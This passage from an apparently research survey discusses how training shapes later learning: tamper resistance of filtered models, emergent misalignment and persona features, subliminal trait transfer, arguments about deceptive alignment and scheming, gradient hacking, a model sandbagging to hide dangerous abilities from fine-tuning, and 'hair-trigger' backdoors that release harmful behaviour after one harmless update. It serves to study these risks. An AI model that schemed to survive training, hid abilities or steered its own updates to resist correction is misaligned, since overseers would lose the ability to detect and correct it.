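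Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that undid each model's protection fastest. They also measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. A novel's worth of text can't contain much medicine, so the filtered model must already have learned most of what it needed for this test, possibly from biology articles and the less medical documents that passed the filter. A model trained without most of the documents on a subject can therefore still need only a short training run to predict them well.

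For the last column, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, which made the model worse at predicting them. To catch up, the largest model trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text as the same-sized model with filtering alone. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's.

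None of the models in the table had learned medicine from the removed documents and then had to forget it, so leftover medical facts in the filtered model can't explain the 20-fold difference. Pretraining made the suppressed model's weights slower to learn medicine, much as BOIL's outer loop made one layer quick to rearrange its features. Pretraining affects how weights respond to later training, as well as what knowledge they store.

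### The same model at a different speed

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the *Deep Ignorance* results reflect how the weights happen to be scaled more than missing knowledge. In a transformer, an attention layer selects which earlier words to use by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves these products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. But it changes the gradients, for the same reason that the lopsided two-weight network learned faster than the balanced one.

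Rosati and colleagues rescaled the published *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and trained them for 293 SGD steps on biosecurity questions. The table shows the models' accuracy on the training questions and on 100 others.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
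| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model let it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn them more slowly than the original filtered model, although it still contained everything it had learned about the subject. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account.

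That conclusion goes further than their results. A model can memorise its training questions, so accuracy on the other questions is a better test of knowledge. On those, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs and 100 questions, both that gap and the claim that filtering makes no difference are uncertain. The training was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attack and used quiz questions instead of scientific papers. The experiment does show that relearning speed is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge a model has kept.

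Another of their experiments supports the rival explanation, that fine-tuning can quickly teach something new. They took BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, taught it to tell world news from business news, and then trained it to forget the difference. It relearned the task in 252 steps on average. The pretrained model without this training learned the task in only 75 steps, while a model with random weights failed to learn it in 1,000. General knowledge of language was evidently enough for fast learning, so fast relearning doesn't prove that a model retained what it was first taught. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model that had unlearned the task could still classify other news topics well, which the pretrained model could not yet do.

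Rosati and colleagues also give a toy case in which the weights contain nothing about the task. A model has one weight *a* and outputs *a* × *x*, where *x* is always 1 or −1 and the correct answer is *x* itself. If *a* starts at 0, the output is always 0, whatever the answer is. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets *a* to 1, which is enough to make the model always right because the input already contains the answer.

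They built a similar case on top of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained a small news classifier on the model's features, then set one of the classifier's matrices to zero so that the classifier gave the same output for every article. Retraining only that matrix usually brought the classifier above 70% accuracy in one step. When they first shrank the neighbouring matrix to 2% of its size, the same recovery took about 306 steps, and at 1.5% the classifier didn't recover within 500 steps. Before retraining, all of these versions gave identical outputs.

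### When a narrow lesson changes everything else

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

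Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. The flawed code alone can't explain the change, though, because the effect largely disappeared when the same code was given an educational purpose, such as use in a security course.

Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning does. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that it erodes safety training, so the model drifts back towards how it behaved before that training. Other researchers think it amplifies something specific, such as a villainous persona that the model learned from stories and arguments in its pretraining data. Both explanations rely on structure already latent in the model. A third explanation is that the weights that training changes to produce bad code also happen to affect other behaviour.

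In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for amplification. They compared models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models with no safety training, which the erosion account can't easily explain. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

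Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model for about 340 steps on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of unrelated questions. When fine-tuned on good advice from the same fields, they did so at most 0.4% of the time.

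Vetter and colleagues then took the models trained on good advice and strengthened single features in their activations, with no further training. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, well above the rate that fine-tuning on bad advice had produced. Only a fifth of the features they had picked as likely causes had any effect, though randomly chosen features almost never did. The effects were much weaker in Llama and Qwen models.

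### Finding the persona before fine-tuning

Vetter and colleagues found their features by comparing models after fine-tuning, whereas Nadaf looked for the structure before fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

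Adding these directions to the activations of the original model, which had no misalignment fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout a fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The result from adding them is stronger evidence because it involved no training that could have taught the model misaligned behaviour. Removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked that learning rather than stopped the behaviour from generalising.

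Nadaf also calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model towards a misaligned answer and away from a good one, for each of 75 groups of questions. Insecure code gave a larger shift than the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of the groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the shift that both produced. A first step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers even more closely than one on insecure code.

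The first-step measurement predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, but not which dataset would be more harmful. In free-form answers after 375 steps, models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order. The persona directions existed before training, but measuring one step was a poor way to predict whether a dataset would bring them out.

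*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing pretraining documents that might be the source of the persona didn't help prevent misalignment. All four models in the study became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. One had been pretrained on filtered data, and another had seen extra examples of good AI behaviour.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests a reason why filtering works better for knowledge than for tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of those documents. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no precise facts, and a model could learn it from almost any large body of text. The paper reports a test on models with 1.7 billion weights, whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. The filtering made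 the models only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on villainous content doesn't seem to be enough by itself to cause emergent misalignment either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Bringing out the persona may therefore require examples in which the model itself plays that role, or some other quality of model-written text.

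### Learning a preference from numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training data contain something bad, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal, provided that both models were built from the same base model.

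They also proved a theorem about a single step that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student have the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step to acquire the trait. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be unrelated to the trait. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, then to first order

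teacher's weight change · student's weight change = student's learning rate × (change in the teacher's outputs on those inputs)²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step followed the direction of steepest descent on its own loss, so to first order the student's step can't raise that loss. It usually lowers the loss, and the student acquires some of the trait.

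A small network makes this concrete. It has weights *u*, *v* and *s* and gives two outputs:

preference = *u*

number = *s* × *u* + *v*

Both *u* and *v* start at 0, so both outputs are 0 whatever *s* is. The teacher has *s* = 1 and takes a step that raises its preference to 0.1, which also raises its number to 0.1. Two students then take one step each, with a learning rate of 0.5, to match that number without access to the teacher's preference.

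| Network | *s* | Preference after the step | Number after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Student with the same starting weights | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Student with different starting weights | −1 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

Both students started with identical outputs, trained on identical data, and learned the number perfectly. One acquired half of the teacher's preference and the other acquired the opposite preference, because the sign of *s* determined the direction in which training on the number changed *u*.

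Under the theorem, transfer can be zero, because the two weight changes can be at right angles. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that this can happen when the student trains on highly structured inputs, whose gradients barely overlap with those of the teacher's task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that transfer in language models depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly prevented transfer.

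### How much the shared starting point matters

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student need the same starting weights because the student has to connect the same odd patterns in the numbers with the same trait. More recent experiments show that this requirement is too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

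| What the teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer happened even between unrelated models, but it was usually slight. The strongest cases often followed long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's language ability. The theorem applies only to the first row, because it assumes that both models start fine-tuning with the same weights.

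Part of the signal was also very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, these kept 40–92% of the transfer. Both explanations of fast change therefore apply here. The student learned something new and simple from the data, the number frequencies, but the link between those frequencies and an animal had to come from the student's weights, because the frequencies contain no reference to an animal.

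When the student learned directly from the teacher's word probabilities instead of from numbers, sharing the teacher's starting point gave no consistent advantage. These probabilities can show the trait directly, because they include the probability of the animal's name. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, Tang and colleagues left the animal names out of the loss. This removed almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

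They also tested students from different points in pretraining, again using word probabilities. A teacher from step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from much later in pretraining. Later teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000. The model became able to acquire a preference in this way between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while it was learning to predict ordinary text and without anyone training it to do so.

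## Could ordinary training prepare weights this way without a designer?

In MAML, FAB and TAR, an outer loop scores the starting weights by how the network behaves after a later round of training. Shin and Park used no such loop for their image backdoors, but they also chose their procedure with a user's later fine-tuning in mind. Each step of plain gradient descent follows the slope of the current loss, without accounting for later training. Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they would respond differently to the next step.

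### What successive steps add up to

A series of ordinary steps still has one effect that no single step has. Suppose training takes a step on batch A and then a step on batch B. The second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved, so the two steps end up somewhere slightly different from where both gradients, computed at the start, would have led. Averaged over the two possible orders, the leftover movement is approximately

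½ × learning rate² × gradient of (gradient for A · gradient for B)

This moves the weights towards values where the two batches' gradients agree more, so a step on one batch helps more with the other. Nichol and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that MAML's outer loop contains terms of the same kind.

The effect is small because it contains the square of the learning rate, and it needn't make a network easier to change. In the two-weight network with output *a* × *b* × *x*, the tasks of multiplying by 1.1 and by 0.9 have opposite gradients, and shrinking both is one way to reduce the conflict. With an input of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, each step of plain SGD multiplies *a*² − *b*² by exactly

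1 − (learning rate × error)²

Ordinary training therefore evens out the two weights, whereas MAML's outer loop pushes them apart. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and an error of 0.1, the difference shrinks by one part in ten billion per step. Plain SGD would take a very long time to even out a lopsided network, but it would never produce one from equal weights. Adam doesn't follow this rule, and a real network has many more ways to become sensitive.

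### Learning which text to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that ordinary training can change what a language model learns from later text. They fine-tuned a model in two stages, both with the standard objective of predicting the next token.

The experiment used 4,000 famous people, each with a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and questions that used only the alias, such as what xyz did (the answer is "queen"). Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings with no prior meaning.

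In the first stage, definitions with one tag were always reliable. If one of them linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers about that alias were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always unreliable, so an alias defined as Socrates might come with answers about someone who lived in the UK. Each tag was used for about 1,000 people.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people, about 320 for each tag. The model then answered questions about them and did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, although both sets of definitions were now equally accurate. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

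Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, without an outer loop. They describe the differences as small but significant, and repeated the main experiment 20 times with different random choices. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They also grew as the tag became a better guide to reliability in the first stage, and disappeared when the tag was uninformative.

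On the direct question about names, definitions with a new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one, which complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. The first stage may have weakened learning from the unreliable tag more than it strengthened learning from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. When they combined the two stages into a single run, however, the reliable tag worked better than the new one.

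### Model size, batch size and a possible mechanism

The main experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. Size may matter here mainly because the task requires facts about famous people, which small models often don't know. A much smaller transformer, trained from scratch on a task about lists of numbers, showed a weak version of the effect. An image network with 28.6 million weights did much better on items defined with the reliable tag, as long as its training data covered at least 50 items.

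The effect weakened as batches grew, and practically vanished at about 16,000 examples per batch, essentially the whole dataset. This fits a 2021 theory that SGD tends towards weights where the gradients of different batches are small and similar, and that this tendency weakens with larger batches. But the models trained on large batches also did worse on every kind of question, so the batch-size result doesn't establish the cause.

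Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by comparing gradients after the first stage. For people the model had not yet trained on, they measured how closely the gradient for a definition matched the gradients for questions about the same alias. The match was closer when the definition had the reliable tag, so by the first-order estimate, a step on such a definition should improve the answers more.

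This explains how the weights could favour one tag, but not why the first stage produced such weights. Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. In the standard setup, Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't tell from the model's activations which tag a definition had, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

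The experiment shows that a model can become selectively easier to teach without anyone optimising for that result, though the effect is much milder than in the engineered cases. The second stage made ten passes through the definitions, and the difference in the main experiment was modest. The researchers also arranged the data so that a tag predicted reliability perfectly, which real text rarely does, and they list toy datasets among the study's limitations.

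### Each small change has to improve the score

More worryingly, training could turn a harmless model into a scheming one, meaning a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith considers two ways this could happen. A model might develop long-term goals for unrelated reasons and then start to scheme, or training might create such goals because scheming would raise the model's score.

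His argument from incrementalism applies to the second route. Gradient descent responds only to the effect of tiny changes, so this route would need a continuous path from the harmless goal to the scheming one, with the score improving throughout.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that the path to deceptive alignment could be very short. In his example, a model learns to collect gold coins during each training episode, but its imperfect idea of what the developers want lowers its score. Later it comes to understand that it is in training. If gradient descent then makes it care about gold coins "forever onwards", the model has a reason to do exactly what the developers want, so that it survives training and can collect coins afterwards, and its score rises immediately. Hubinger calls this change short and simple because the model can use the planning ability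 it already has.

Carlsmith doubts that the gradient would reflect this benefit. The example removes the time limit all at once, whereas gradient descent works in small steps, so relaxing the limit slightly would have to improve the score. A model that cares about coins for a little longer than one episode may have no reason to play along with training, especially if it doesn't expect to escape further training within that time. Carlsmith compares this to making a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and expecting him to start planning for the distant future.

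A toy example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one weight, *c*, sets how much the model cares about coins after the episode. The model scores 0.7 if it follows its rough goals and 1 if it does what training rewards, which happens only when *c* is above 0.3. At *c* = 0, the slope of the score is zero, so gradient descent does not raise *c*, even though raising it above 0.3 would increase the score from 0.7 to 1.

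Now suppose that the model plays along with a probability that rises smoothly:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (*c* − 0.3)))

The slope at *c* = 0 is then about 0.015, a hundredth of its value at *c* = 0.3. Gradient descent could follow this slope, but a small opposing effect would cancel it. Carlsmith mentions one such effect, that a model wastes effort when it pursues things that don't affect its score. Adam largely ignores the size of a gradient, so under Adam the slope's direction and steadiness would matter more than its steepness.

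Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument decisive. People have wrongly claimed that eyes could not evolve through small improvements, and he thinks intuitions about networks with billions of weights could be wrong in the same way. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

### Redirecting existing machinery or building new machinery

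How much of the model the gold-coin change has to alter depends on how the model is organised. Carlsmith describes one extreme as a "goal slot" attached to a separate engine that plans and acts. Changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole engine. At the other extreme, the model's goals are mixed up with habits, patterns of attention and rules of thumb suited to short episodes. Training would then have to alter many parts of the model before its long-term planning worked well enough to raise its score.

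Robert Kirk raised a related objection in a reply to Hubinger's talk, arguing that the model can't have long-term goals unless its picture of the world and its planning already extend that far into the future. Some of its existing goals may also make sense only within an episode, such as starting to wrap up a task when time is running out. Removing the time limit from such a goal would not produce a useful long-term goal.

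When someone asked Hubinger about a model that replaces its rough goals with a better representation of what the developers want, he suggested that a new circuit would develop alongside the old ones and gradually take over as it proved more useful. Carlsmith describes a similar route to scheming, in which one long-term drive among many has already led to some scheming, and training then gives that part of the model increasing influence. He finds it easier to see how the gradient could favour this, because that part already works and contributes to the score.

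The objection that training works in small steps is much weaker when the behaviour itself doesn't have to raise the score. In the gate example, the stored behaviour supplied no gradient, and the training step released it only because changing the same weight improved a harmless prediction. Something similar may happen in emergent misalignment, if fine-tuning brings out a persona that the model learned in pretraining. Each small change would improve the score, but for a reason unrelated to the behaviour that eventually appears.

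### Could a model protect its own weights?

In the 2019 post *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger imagined a model that deliberately steers its own updates, for example by making itself more brittle, so that changing its objective damages its performance. SEAM gives a model a comparable property, but a developer builds it in, using direct access to the gradients.

EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt to build an example by hand. The participants found neither a good example nor a proof that one is impossible.

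The March 2026 forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* addresses this question using past results on tamper resistance. It considers a developer who suspects a model of deliberately doing badly on tests for a dangerous ability. The developer fine-tunes the model on correct answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then gives it new questions. To keep the ability hidden, the model would need weights that resist this fine-tuning.

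The post argues that such weights would be hard for a model to find:

1. TAR searches for weights that resist fine-tuning, using meta-learning and full control over the data and the optimiser.
2. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still undo its protection.
3. A model can affect its training only through its outputs and internal activations, and designers can intervene on those too, as well as on the training process itself.
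4. If designers with more options can't find resistant weights, a model of roughly human ability should find it at least as hard.

The post acknowledges that current defences may be poor and that better ones may succeed. Most are applied after pretraining, whereas a model with its own aims might emerge earlier and have longer to act. Filtering the pretraining data gives more durable protection, but according to the post, such a model could not plausibly arise that way. The post's conclusion also covers only supervised fine-tuning and models not far above human ability.

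Another gap in the post's argument is that the defences failed against determined attackers, which is a harder test than a model would face. A developer checking for a hidden ability might make only one or two attempts, and might stop within the 500 steps that TAR's protection often lasted. Resistance can also exist without anyone searching for resistant weights, since Rosati and colleagues slowed a model's relearning just by rescaling its attention weights. The post's argument is therefore stronger when the developer checks thoroughly.

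Commenters on the post disagreed about whether training can always be reversed. One suggested that SGD behaves roughly like Bayesian learning, in which suitable new evidence can undo any earlier change, but added that removing a backdoor might in practice require knowing its trigger. Another doubted that common optimisers are reversible, and asked how anyone would change the loss to make a network unlearn an exact method of arithmetic.

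Several replies treated reinforcement learning as a different case, because the model generates its own training examples and can avoid producing the ones that would change it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning this way, but supervised fine-tuning on benign examples quickly restored the hidden abilities.

### Weights that change too easily

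The forum argument doesn't extend to weights arranged to change easily, because designers have succeeded in finding those. FAB's planted behaviours usually took hundreds of steps to appear, but newer work has reduced this to a single step. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prepared Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well as released and badly after one update on harmless data. Their loss has two main terms:

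total loss = loss on good answers at the current weights + loss on bad answers after one harmless step

The harmless step used 32 ordinary instructions with answers from the Alpaca dataset. As in FAB, the researchers ignored the second derivatives. They prepared separate models to comply with harmful requests, to answer trivia questions dishonestly, and to recall facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. They then tested a single training step on the original 32 examples and on three other datasets.

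| Prepared model and test | Before the step | Same 32 examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safe responses | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama, correct trivia answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama, "forgotten" facts | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral, safe responses | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
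| Mistral, correct trivia answers | 61.4% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
| Mistral, "forgotten" facts | 0% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

One step can therefore switch on a hidden behaviour in a working language model. The user's data doesn't have to match the designer's exactly, but it does have to be fairly similar, since a step on mathematics problems had little effect. Bakman and colleagues add in an abstract of the work that the misbehaviour persists through hundreds of further updates.

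The step also has to be large enough. The method worked with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001, but not 0.00001. At the smallest size, Llama gave safe responses to 54% of harmful requests before the step and 53% after it, so the preparation had not hidden the harmful behaviour and the step barely changed it. This supports the explanation suggested for FAB's failure with very short simulations, that the two terms of the loss conflict when they are evaluated at nearly the same weights.

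Bakman and colleagues also proved that tests of a model's outputs can't rule out such a trigger. Their proof generalises the lopsided two-weight network. A designer can replace two successive weight matrices, *W*₁ and *W*₂, with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹, where *A* is any invertible matrix, without changing the outputs, because *A* cancels. *A* doesn't cancel in the gradients, so apart from degenerate cases, the designer can choose it so that one training step on a given batch produces a given forbidden answer. With more hidden units, the designer can store more forbidden answers.

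They tested the last point by hiding random sequences in Llama and revealing them with one training step. The number they could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank of the LoRA addition, from 2 to 16. They take this as evidence that larger models can hide more, though the experiment varied the number of trainable weights in one model, not its size.

The designers' success doesn't show that a model could arrange its own weights like this, because a model has fewer options than a designer. Failure by designers would be evidence against a model doing so. The construction in the proof also needs an *A* chosen for a particular batch and answer. The current outputs don't depend on *A*, so training on the current loss doesn't favour that *A* over any other.

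Bakman and colleagues don't claim that hair triggers arise in ordinary training, though they think milder forms might, such as misbehaviour after several harmless updates. Their unprepared models provide a small direct test. On the same harmful requests, Llama's rate of safe responses was 97.5% before training and between 97.3% and 98.7% after one step with a step size of 0.0001. Mistral's rate fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after the step on mathematics problems, the largest drop in that test. These two models had no hair trigger for harmful requests on the data tested, but the result is weak evidence about behaviours or updates that nobody tried.
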